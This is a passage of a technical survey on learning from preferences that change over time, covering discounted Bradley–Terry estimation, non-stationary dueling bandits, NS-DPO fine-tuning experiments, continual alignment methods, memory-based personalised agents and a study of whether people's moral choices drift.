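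A simplified calculation shows how much the timing matters. If each step revealed its weights directly, apart from noise, the estimate would be a weighted average of past weights. A move followed by $k$ steps of data would leave a share $\gamma^k$ of its length as tracking error. With $\gamma=0.937$, the tracking error at the end of 100 steps depends on when the weights moved:

| When the weights move | Tracking error as a share of $B_T$ |
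|---|---|
| During the middle third, as in the simulation | At most 4% |
| Evenly throughout, in one direction | 16% |
| All at the last step | 100% |

The simulation is therefore an easy case, since the drift ends long before the test.

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) makes the source of the problem clearer. Its error bound for a single date gives the most weight to the most recent moves, so a jump raises the bound most just after it happens and less at each later date. Summed over all dates, the bounds give a total proportional to $B_T/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$. The tracking term of Son and colleagues contains this total divided by $T$, which is an average over dates, but they apply it to the last date alone. Their proof drops the size of each move from a sum over dates, bounds the sum and then puts the sizes back. That works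 if the drift is spread evenly over a long record, but not if it comes at the end.

If the drift is spread evenly over time, the full bound also suggests a better discount. Minimising the bound over $\gamma$ gives $1-\gamma$ of order $(B_T/n)^{2/3}$ and regret of order $\sqrt d\,(B_T/n)^{1/3}$. Kernel smoothing has the same cube-root rate.

### Constraints on the weights and features

Son and colleagues constrain the true weights to sum to zero. If each item had its own score, this constraint would remove an ambiguity, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. With a linear reward, adding the same constant to every weight leaves the comparisons unchanged only if the features of all responses to a prompt have the same sum. Otherwise the comparisons already determine the overall level of the weights, and the constraint may exclude the correct weights.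 It would exclude them in the simulation, where the true weights sum to 4 at the beginning and end and to as much as 5.7 in between.

The coverage assumption also needs a correction. It requires the features to vary in every direction across the whole dataset, including from prompt to prompt. The proof treats the two responses in a pair as independent draws, although both answer the same prompt. A feature such as prompt length may vary widely across the dataset and still cancel in every comparison. The assumption should instead require enough variation among responses to the same prompt. If that holds in every direction, the comparisons identify all the weights and the sum-to-zero constraint is unnecessary.

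### Earlier bounds and an unknown budget

This theory comes from bandit problems. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) points out that a comparison fits the same framework if the feature difference $z_i$ replaces the chosen option's features. The bounds apply to the total regret over $T$ steps, and dividing them by $T$ bounds the average regret per step.

Early papers on windows, discounts and restarts for linear rewards claimed a total of order $T^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound. According to Faury and colleagues, Touati and Vincent found an error in these proofs in 2021, and the corrected rate is $T^{3/4}$. For nonlinear outcomes such as wins and losses, Faury and colleagues proved $T^{4/5}$ in general and recovered $T^{2/3}$ when every option has only one non-zero feature. For comparisons, this would mean that the two responses always differ in exactly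 one feature. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023) improved the general rate to $T^{3/4}$ in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits*. Dividing by $T$ gives $T^{-1/4}$ per step, which is the same rate as the $n^{-1/4}$ in the theorem of Son and colleagues.

Each analysis recommends its own discount. For the eight-weight example, ignoring constants, they give:

| Analysis | Total regret | $1-\gamma$ | Effective steps |
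|---|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues, one non-zero feature | $B_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $(B_T/(dT))^{2/3}$ | 40 |
| Faury and colleagues, any features | $B_T^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ | $(B_T/(\sqrt d\,T))^{2/5}$ | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues, linear outcomes | $B_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | $(B_T/(dT))^{1/2}$ | 16 |
| Wang and colleagues, nonlinear outcomes | $B_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | $(kcB_T/(dT))^{1/2}$ | 100 |

In the last row, $k$ and $c$ are the largest and smallest slopes of the logistic curve, and the value assumes win probabilities between 10% and 90%. Wang and colleagues never let $1-\gamma$ fall below $1/T$, and this floor sets the value. They also give a separate bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear outcomes when the drift is tiny. The recommended memory ranges from 6 steps to the whole record, so none of these formulas is reliable as a precise setting.

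All four formulas also require $B_T$, which is unknown in practice. Faury and colleagues propose running many learners with different discounts and having a master algorithm choose one for each block of $d\sqrt T$ steps, based on the rewards so far. When the drift is large enough, this preserves the $T^{2/3}$ rate of the one-feature case, but the method needs very many steps. With eight weights of total length at most 2 and 10,000 steps, there are 44 candidate discounts but only 13 blocks to try them in. With a million steps, there are 64 candidates and 125 blocks.

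Wang and colleagues describe another algorithm, MASTER, which restarts when it detects too much change. It reaches the optimal $T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing the budget, provided the set of options stays fixed. Someone with a finished dataset cannot try out policies this way, but can hold out the latest comparisons and choose the discount that predicts them best.

### When the learner chooses the comparisons

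A learner that keeps receiving feedback can correct itself after preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that without such feedback, even one change can cause many mistakes. Suppose the right action switches from one option to another at a random, unannounced time. The best plan made in advance is to switch halfway through, and it is wrong a quarter of the time on average. A learner whose feedback reveals the right action after each mistake makes only about one mistake per change.

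In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner picks two items in each round and sees which one wins. Let $a_t^*$ be the best item in round $t$, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the two that the learner picks. The *dynamic regret* adds up how far the picks fall short of the current best item:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac12\Big[\big(P_t(a_t^*\text{ beats }a_t)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(P_t(a_t^*\text{ beats }b_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

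It is zero only if the learner always pits the best item against itself, which reveals nothing. Every informative comparison therefore has a cost.

Static regret, which compares the learner with a single fixed item, can hide a failure to adapt. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games for 200 rounds and in 20% for the next 200. A learner that picks A for both sides of every comparison has no static regret against A, and none against B because its gain in the first half cancels its loss in the second. Its dynamic regret, measured against the better item in each round, is $200\times0.3=60$.

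Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. In every round, each copy picks one item and gives more weight to items that win. It also adds a small share of its total weight to every item, so an item that has been losing can recover quickly if preferences change.

For $K$ items, they prove two bounds on dynamic regret, up to logarithmic factors:

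$$\sqrt{SKT}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of times the preferences switch, and $V_T$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any win probability from one round to the next, so $V_T$ is a variation budget for probabilities instead of weights. Both bounds have the best possible order.

With 10 items, 100,000 rounds and 25 switches, the first bound is about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the probabilities instead change slightly in every round, by a total of 1, the first bound exceeds the largest possible regret, while the second is about 4,600.

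These rates require knowing $S$ or $V_T$ in advance. If $S$ is unknown, the first guarantee weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is 25,000 in the example with 25 switches.

### Adapting without knowing the drift

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes this requirement. Its bound depends on $S^{\text{CW}}$, the number of times the *Condorcet winner* changes. The Condorcet winner is the item that beats every other item more than half the time, which in a Bradley–Terry model is the item with the highest score. If A is always the best item while B and C swap places in every round, the preferences change $T$ times but the Condorcet winner stays the same.

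The algorithm works in episodes:

1. It starts with all items on a list of good ones. In each round it compares two items drawn at random from those currently in play.
2. It drops an item from the list if, over any stretch of the episode, some other item has done better against it than chance could plausibly explain.
3. At random times it starts a *replay*, which brings all the items back into play for a while. If a dropped item has become the best, the replay gives it a chance to beat those still on the list.
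4. When no good items are left, it concludes that the best item has changed, and it starts a new episode.

Replays vary in length because small changes take more rounds to detect than large ones. After 10,000 rounds of an episode, the probability of starting a replay in a given round is 1 in 400 for a 16-round replay and 1 in 3,200 for a 1,024-round replay. Replays of every length become rarer as the episode goes on, which limits the number of rounds spent checking when nothing has changed.

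The regret is of order $K\sqrt{S^{\text{CW}}T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner does not need to know how many changes occur or when. But the rule for dropping items is very cautious. With 10 items and 100,000 rounds, an item that loses to another 80% of the time would take about 147,000 rounds to be dropped, even if the rule's unspecified constant is set to 1. The theorem shows that adaptation is possible, but the algorithm would need a less cautious rule to be useful at this scale.

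Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, improve the dependence on the number of items from $K$ to $\sqrt K$. They also count only *significant* shifts, which occur once every item has accumulated substantial regret over some stretch since the last such shift, so a brief change of leader need not count.

This result relies on two conditions on an item's advantage over another, which is the amount by which its probability of winning exceeds one half. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's advantage over C must be at least as large as either of the other two advantages and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. For example, if A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, A's advantage over C is 0.38, while A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C are both 0.23.

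Without these conditions, the goal is impossible in general. Suk and Agarwal construct a case in which A barely beats B and B barely beats C, but A always beats C. A coin flip in each round decides whether this order or its reverse applies. The learner then sees even odds in every comparison, although B is always nearly as good as the current winner. It cannot tell that B is the safe choice, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Bradley–Terry scores rule out this case because two tiny score differences cannot add up to a guaranteed win.

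When preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner. A learner can then aim for the Borda winner, the item with the highest average win probability. Saha and Gupta extend their method to this goal, but *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) points out that their bound again requires knowing the amount of drift, and proves a better one.

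## Fine-tuning language models on dated preferences

A bandit learner can collect new comparisons after preferences change, but a company fine-tuning a language model usually has a fixed set of judgments, gathered over months or years, and wants a model that suits people now. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025, applies the discounted likelihood to this problem.

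### From a reward to a language model

Write $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that a language model responds to prompt $x$ with $a$. RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from a starting model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for differing. The best policy has an exact formula,

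$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt. It is a common shift, so it cancels in every comparison, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

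$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\sigma(h),\qquad h=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)}.$$

The two terms of $h$ are the *implicit rewards* of the responses. DPO adjusts the language model itself to minimise $-\log\sigma(h)$, averaged over the pairs, where $a$ is the preferred response.

### The discounted loss

In the dynamic model, each date has its own reward function and therefore its own best policy. NS-DPO trains only the policy for the latest date, $T$. It scores every pair in the dataset with that policy's implicit rewards and applies the same discount as before:

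$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\log\sigma(h_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of pair $i$. The method adds one parameter, $\gamma$, to ordinary DPO, and it does not estimate what people wanted at earlier dates.

For a pair $k$ steps older than the latest ones, a step of gradient descent moves the model in the direction

$$\gamma^k\,\big(1-\sigma(h)\big)\,\tau\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid x)\big).$$

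The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, as in DPO. The factor $1-\sigma(h)$ is large when the model ranks the two responses opposite to the label. It therefore gives an outdated pair more weight as the model learns the new preference, and the discount has to outweigh this increase.

Suppose one person prefers $a$ to $a'$ now, and another preferred $a'$ to $a$ $k$ steps earlier, so the older judgment has $\gamma^k$ times the weight of the newer one. If $p$ is the model's probability that $a$ wins, the gradients from the two judgments cancel when $1-p=\gamma^k p$, so $p=1/(1+\gamma^k)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, $p$ settles at 74% if the judgments are 20 steps apart and at 93% if they are 50 steps apart. A gap of about 57 steps gives 95%.

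In the earlier example, seven old judgments outweighed three recent ones, so ordinary training favoured the response that people now reject. If the old judgments are 50 steps older, discounting by 0.95 per step gives an 85% preference for the response people now favour. If they are 20 steps older, that preference is only 54%.

### The rotating weights

The first experiment by Son and colleagues is the simulation with eight rotating weights described earlier, which uses no language model. Each prompt is a list of four random numbers $x_1,\dots,x_4$ between 0 and 1, and there are 16 numbered responses. After training, the researchers measured reward accuracy on 100 pairs at step 101 and averaged it over ten random seeds.

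Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO reached about the same accuracy as a sliding window in fewer training steps. The best window covered 33 time steps, almost exactly the period after the weights stopped changing. A window of ten time steps ended up about as accurate but trained more slowly, and longer windows lost accuracy because they included outdated pairs.

The new preference in this simulation is very simple. With the final weights, the reward of response $a$ is

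$$\frac{1}{a+1}\sum_{j=1}^4\sin(\pi x_j),$$

and none of these sines is negative. The lower-numbered response is therefore always better, whatever the prompt. Under the original weights, the better response depended on the prompt. This may help to explain why a wide range of discounts worked, including $\gamma=0.5$, which gives half of the total weight to the 20 pairs from the last step. A more complicated new preference would need more recent data.

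### Opinions that move from one country to another

The remaining experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. They train only a small set of added weights to save computing power.

Son and colleagues built one dataset from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They turned these shares into pairwise preferences. If 60% of Americans chose one answer and 20% another, the first wins a comparison with probability $60/(60+20)=75\%$. Labels for the first 33 steps follow American opinion. Over the next third of the steps, the probabilities change linearly to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stay there for the last third.

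The researchers kept only answers whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, and took 10,000 training pairs. The test questions did not appear in training. With $\gamma=0.95$, the last third of the record gets about 82% of the total weight, instead of the 33% it would get with equal weighting.

NS-DPO reached a reward accuracy above 60% for all three countries, while methods that ignored the date reached about 55%. The best possible accuracy may be well below 100%, because the labels are random draws. If 62.5% of comparisons favour one answer, a model that always predicts that answer is still wrong on 37.5% of the labels. Without knowing the best possible accuracy for each country, it is hard to tell whether 60% is a modest result or close to that limit.

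Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this did no better than DPO without the time step. The approach is more flexible in principle than a discount, since the model could learn a different preference for each step and still use all of the data. But the model would have had to learn from 10,000 noisy labels how a number in the prompt should change its answers, and then extend the pattern to step 101, which was not in its training data. Using a more capable model, or real dates that the model already associates with events, might work better.

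### A sudden change of reward model

The next dataset takes its prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and its labels from two existing reward models. PairRM labels the training pairs before a change point, and ArmoRM labels the later ones and the test set. The change point is step 51, 66 or 81. Son and colleagues also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%. Each version has 10,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs.

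When the models disagree on every pair, all the old labels are wrong by the new standard. The number of recent steps then determines how much of the training signal is correct:

| Change at step | Steps with new labels | Correct labels, ordinary DPO | Weight on correct labels, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20 | 20% | 65% |

Discounting helps most when preferences change late and for most pairs, and the accuracy gap in such cases reached about 20 points. NS-DPO stayed above 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. With fewer than 14 steps of new labels, the data would favour the old preferences even after discounting.

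When the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of pairs, the two methods performed about equally. In those cases, if the change came at step 51 or 66, most of the labels used to train ordinary DPO were still correct. With 500 test pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling error could also hide small differences.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when ArmoRM supplied all the labels, so preferences did not change. This matters because developers rarely know whether preferences have drifted. But when preferences are stable, discounting with $\gamma=0.95$ makes random errors as large as they would be with about 3,850 equally weighted pairs instead of 10,000. This made no visible difference, which suggests that 3,850 pairs were enough for these labels. Human labels are noisier, so losing data could matter more with them.

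### From helpful to harmless

The last dataset uses prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, many of which invite an unsafe answer. The labels come from two ArmoRM ratings, helpfulness before the change and safety after it. A detailed answer to a question about robbing a shop could win at first and lose later. There are 15,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and the two ratings disagree on 70%, 80% or 90% of the pairs.

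NS-DPO again beat DPO and IPO, a related method that also ignores dates, and its lead grew as the change came closer to the present. But this time the researchers set the discount from the date of the change, $t_{\text{cp}}$:

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{\text{cp}}}.$$

This gives a discount factor of about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, the pairs from before the change get less than 1% of the total weight. With the fixed discount of 0.95 from the UltraFeedback experiment, they would have kept about 35% of the weight after a change at step 81. The formula therefore uses the time of the change, which a developer would normally have to estimate. It also fails for very recent changes, giving a negative discount factor for a change at step 96.

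A developer who knew when preferences changed could discard all earlier pairs. For a change at step 81, this would leave 3,000 current pairs at full weight. A discount of 0.76 gives the same precision as about 1,100 pairs, because it also reduces the weight of current pairs. The language-model experiments did not include a sliding window, so they do not show whether discounting is better than discarding old data.

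In another version of this dataset, the preferences shift gradually from helpfulness to safety between steps 33 and 66. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. Its accuracy depended on the discount, but both values tried were better than no discount.

The published formula for this gradual change seems to have its weights reversed. It gives the reward between steps 33 and 66 as

$$r_0\,\frac{t-33}{33}+r_1\left(1-\frac{t-33}{33}\right),$$

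where $r_0$ is helpfulness and $r_1$ is safety. At step 33 this equals $r_1$, so labels would jump to safety, drift back towards helpfulness and jump to safety again at step 66. Swapping the two weights gives the gradual change that the text describes. If the error is only in print, it does not affect the results.

### Ranking pairs and writing answers

All of these experiments measure whether the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. They do not test the text that the fine-tuned model writes, which can differ considerably from the responses that the implicit reward ranks highly.

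Suppose people used to prefer response $a'$ and now prefer $a$. Before fine-tuning, the log-probabilities are −100 for $a$ and −90 for $a'$. Afterwards they are −105 and −97. The log-probability of $a$ fell by 5 and that of $a'$ by 7, so $a$ has the higher implicit reward and the pair counts as correct. But the model is still about 3,000 times more likely to write $a'$ than $a$.

Before applying any of the methods, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred responses in the dataset, without discounting older ones. These included responses that won only under the old preferences. The resulting model then served as the reference. Reward accuracy measures changes relative to the reference, so it cannot detect outdated behavior that the reference already has. A fairer test would have people, or the reward model for the latest date, judge newly generated answers.

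The drift is also simpler than any a company is likely to see. The researchers chose its timing and concentrated on answers or pairs where the old and new preferences differ. In the experiments with two reward models, each label source is perfectly consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. Such controlled data are useful because the right answer at step 101 is known. They show that old labels can mislead DPO and that a suitable discount can fix the problem, but they don't show how much the discount would help with real feedback.

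### The missing test with real dates

As of December 2026, no follow-up study appears to have tested discounted DPO on preference pairs with real dates. The closest experiment, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), fits a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers in one session and measures the model's errors on answers from later sessions.

*WASP* (2026) provides some evidence from other kinds of dated text, Amazon reviews and paper abstracts. Texts by the same person were less similar when they were written further apart in time. When a language model had to predict a person's later writing, the most recent part of that person's history helped more than a randomly chosen earlier part. This supports giving recent data more weight for personalisation. But a person's reviews may change because they buy different things, even if they would still judge any given pair of responses the same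 way.

*HorizonBench* (2026) uses generated conversations on a six-month calendar. After a simulated user's preference changes, the old preference appears as a distractor among the possible answers. The benchmark records when the user last expressed each preference, so it can separate a failure to find the preference from a failure to update it. The dates and preference changes are artificial.

Several recent methods have similar names or aims but address different problems. The "temporal decay" in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reduces the weight of later words within a response, regardless of when anyone judged it. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) varies the weights across the turns of one conversation. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model cope with shifts in preferences, including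 those due to cultural trends. This robustness is useful when nobody knows how preferences will change, whereas discounting older comparisons helps a model follow a change that has already appeared in the data.

### Protecting old preferences

Discounting assumes that older judgments are more likely to be out of date. *Continual alignment* is instead meant to preserve what a model learned earlier, mainly by preventing *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data destroys older abilities.

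Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, state the goal after $k$ training tasks as maximising

$$\sum_{j=1}^k E_{(x,a,a')\sim P_j}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big)\Big],$$

where $P_j$ is the distribution of preferences in task $j$. Every task counts fully however old it is, as with $\gamma=1$. One model can meet this goal if the tasks involve different prompts. But if two tasks give opposite labels to the same pair, with equal weight, the best it can do is to rate the responses equally.

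*COPR* (2024) trains a model on one task at a time. For each task, it computes a target from the policy formula above, using the previous task's policy as the reference. With two ranked responses, it assigns rewards of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the target is a fixed probability, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the responses and can overfit the few old examples reused in training. COPR also stores 5% of each old task's data. While training on a new task, it penalises the model if its fit to the old targets becomes worse than it was when the new task began, and it keeps raising the penalty while the fit remains worse.

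In the paper's experiment, Llama-7B was trained to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, and finally to write positive film reviews. COPR's average score at the end was 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO with the same amount of stored data scored 0.758, and retraining on all the data whenever a task arrived scored 0.786. From when each earlier task was learned to the end of training, its score fell by an average of 0.029 with COPR and 0.024 with DPO. COPR therefore scored higher than DPO because it learned each task better, even though it forgot slightly more. Removing COPR's constraints lowered its average score to 0.700.

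Continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO) works within the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. It reweights the training examples to balance learning from new feedback against keeping earlier behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, its original test used two parts of a single dataset of Reddit summaries. They re-ran it with their own method, LifeAlign, on a sequence of six tasks that included helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. A language model graded the answers:

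| Method | Final average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Replaying stored examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all tasks together | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign replays old examples too, but it changes the loss to $-(1-p)^2\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled preference. Pairs on which the model already confidently agrees with the label then have very little influence. After each task, LifeAlign also removes noise from the change in the model's weights and halves the part that overlaps with earlier changes.

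The modified loss would be a poor choice if preferences had reversed. An old pair that contradicts current preferences has a low $p$, so it would get almost the full weight. Suppose three new judgments oppose each old one on the same pair. Ordinary DPO would settle at a 75% preference for the response people now favour, but LifeAlign's loss would settle at about 60%. The six tasks do not test this, because they cover different kinds of behaviour instead of relabelling the same pairs.

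In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that most continual alignment methods address forgetting, but few deal with conflicts between old and new preferences. They also call for evaluations that follow models over longer periods.

A developer may face both problems at once. Suppose labelers three years ago preferred long answers and refusals to help with weapons, while this year's labelers saw only harmless prompts and preferred short answers. Discounting all old pairs equally would reduce the influence of the refusal examples as much as that of the length examples. Giving all old pairs full weight would protect the refusals but keep the answers too long. The developer could discount only the pairs about length, but someone would then have to decide which preferences should last.

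*WASP* includes a small test that requires this distinction. A simulated user's film ratings establish preferences for several genres. New ratings then reverse some of these preferences, confirm others and leave out some genres. The model should change its predictions only for the genres where the preference reversed.

### Revising a record of one user's preferences

If an assistant serves one person, it can store that person's preferences as text and edit them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proposes such a system, PAHF, which does not need to retrain its language model. PAHF keeps short notes for each user, such as a favourite drink, and looks up the relevant ones before acting. If the request is still ambiguous, it asks a question. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the closest existing note, or adds a new one if none is similar enough.

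The paper tested PAHF on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. Each test had four phases. The agent learned the users' preferences from feedback, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. These are the success rates in the two tests:

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
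|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its old notes made requests seem clear, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated preferences. Corrections solved most of this problem. Adding questions to corrections raised household success after the change by only 0.5 points, less than the standard error of either figure, though the benefit in shopping was larger. (The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the household results after the change, but its table lists them as the results before it.)

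The two tests are hard to compare directly, because the changed preferences may be easier or harder to satisfy than the original ones. In the household tasks, even the agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%. It did not improve in the shopping tasks, so the other agents' large gains there probably came from further learning.

Rewriting a note is much faster than discounting because a single correction can completely replace an outdated preference without changing unrelated notes. This suits a user who says directly what has changed, and the simulated users gave informative corrections. It would suit crowdsourced pairwise labels much less well, because a single contrary judgment is weak evidence of change, and a system that rewrote its record after each one would mostly follow noise.

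## Whether human judgments drift, and what else can look like drift

Someone who prefers answer A in March and answer B in June may have changed their mind, or may have found the choice close both times. If a different person answers in June, or the prompt is different, the switch may not reflect a change in anyone's preferences. A dynamic Bradley–Terry model can show a changing score difference in all of these cases, so a change in the fitted curve is not by itself evidence that preferences changed.

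### Four causes of a changed answer

Suppose a person has a fixed probability $p$ of choosing A. Two independent answers then differ by chance with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for $p=0.9$, whether they come an hour apart or a year apart. If the person's preference changes, so that the probability becomes $p'$, the answers differ with probability

$$p(1-p')+p'(1-p).$$

If the probability of a given answer falls from $p = 90\%$ to $p' = 50\%$, an answer from before the change and one from after it differ 50% of the time. Two answers from before the change differ 18% of the time and two from after it differ 50% of the time, an average of 34%. The rate across the change is always higher than that average, by $(p-p')^2$.

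A change in the mix of judges can shift the average preference even if no one changes their mind. If 70% of younger judges and 40% of older ones prefer A, and the younger share of the panel falls from 80% to 20%, support for A drops from 64% to 46%. A change in the mix of prompts has a similar effect. A model that is better at English than at Russian will lose more often as Russian prompts become more common.

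Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Same people, same prompt and answers | New people, same prompt and answers | Same two models, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Answers differ equally often at any gap | Only sampling error | Only sampling error |
| Changed preference | Answers differ more often across the change than the average of before and after | Average moves, unless changes cancel | Average moves, unless changes cancel |
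| Different judges | No effect | Average moves | Average moves if the judges change |
| Different questions | No effect | No effect | Average moves |

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* tested the same people in up to five sessions, with repeated comparisons. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and five sessions took a little over eight days on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

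Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats. On average, 6% to 20% of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual answer to it. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Chance alone could produce these rates. A person with a fixed 94% chance of choosing one patient will choose the other 6% of the time, and with an 80% chance, 20% of the time. The paper argues that the changes are more than random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern from chance. The paper defines a difficult comparison as one with a small score difference, which in the model makes the odds nearly even, so answers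 change more often.

A better test, which the design allows, would compare repeats within a session with repeats in different sessions. Those within a session are minutes apart, which leaves little time for a preference to change, while those in different sessions are usually days apart. If answers differed more often between sessions than within them, random variation at a constant rate could not explain the difference. The paper's stability measure combines both kinds of repeat.

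### What 60 answers can show

The researchers also fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session. They then measured how often two sessions' models made the same prediction on 10,000 random comparisons, adjusted so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

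Sampling noise could explain much of the disagreement, though not its growth over time. Suppose a person's weights never change, the features have variance 1, and the weights have length 2. The person then chooses the higher-scoring patient about 78% of the time. The average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.15, so the fitted weights have an error variance of about $1/(60\times0.15)=0.11$ in each direction. Seven of the eight directions are perpendicular to the true weights, and the errors in these seven combine to a length of $\sqrt{7\times0.11}\approx0.88$, which tilts the fitted weights by about 24 degrees. Two independent fits therefore differ by about 33 degrees and disagree on 33/180, or 18%, of new comparisons.

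The same approximation for more and less consistent people gives:

| Chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient | Disagreement between two sessions' models | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 14% | 0.7 |
| 78% | 18% | 0.6 |
| 67% | 28% | 0.4 |

These disagreement rates are probably a little low, because 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights. Noise can also explain the strong correlation (0.65) between answer stability and model stability, since a person who answers less consistently scores worse on both measures even if their preferences don't change.

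The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of change. Every session has the same number of answers, so sampling noise alone would reduce agreement between sessions one and five no more than between sessions one and two. But the decline could also arise because only people who stayed in the study provide data for the longest gaps, and they may differ from the rest. Participants may also have answered less carefully in later sessions.

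### Simpler reasoning or random answers

The researchers split participants at the median of each stability measure. Among the 196 people with stable answers, the fitted models depended on fewer features as the sessions went on. The paper suggests that these people simplified their reasoning, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Sampling noise alone would not make the models steadily simpler, but the same pattern would appear if people kept the same priorities and became more consistent, because their fitted models would contain fewer spurious weights.

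Another 153 people had unstable answers and unstable models. They used many features, and the importance of each feature changed substantially between sessions. The paper suggests that they answered more randomly or treated each case separately. The remaining 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and the paper describes their preferences as having changed little.

The paper's "model shift" measure exaggerates change in the group of 153. It adds up the squared changes in feature importance from session to session, so it can never fall. Its correlation with session number in this group was 0.74. Even with fixed preferences, noisy fits would produce a correlation of about 0.8 if the increments varied by half their average size.

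Prediction errors, too, can come from either noise or change. For a neural network that gives each patient a Bradley–Terry score, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with unstable answers and models than for the 147 with stable ones. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. In the table above, the highest possible prediction accuracy is 17 points higher for the most consistent person than for the least consistent, although neither changes their mind.

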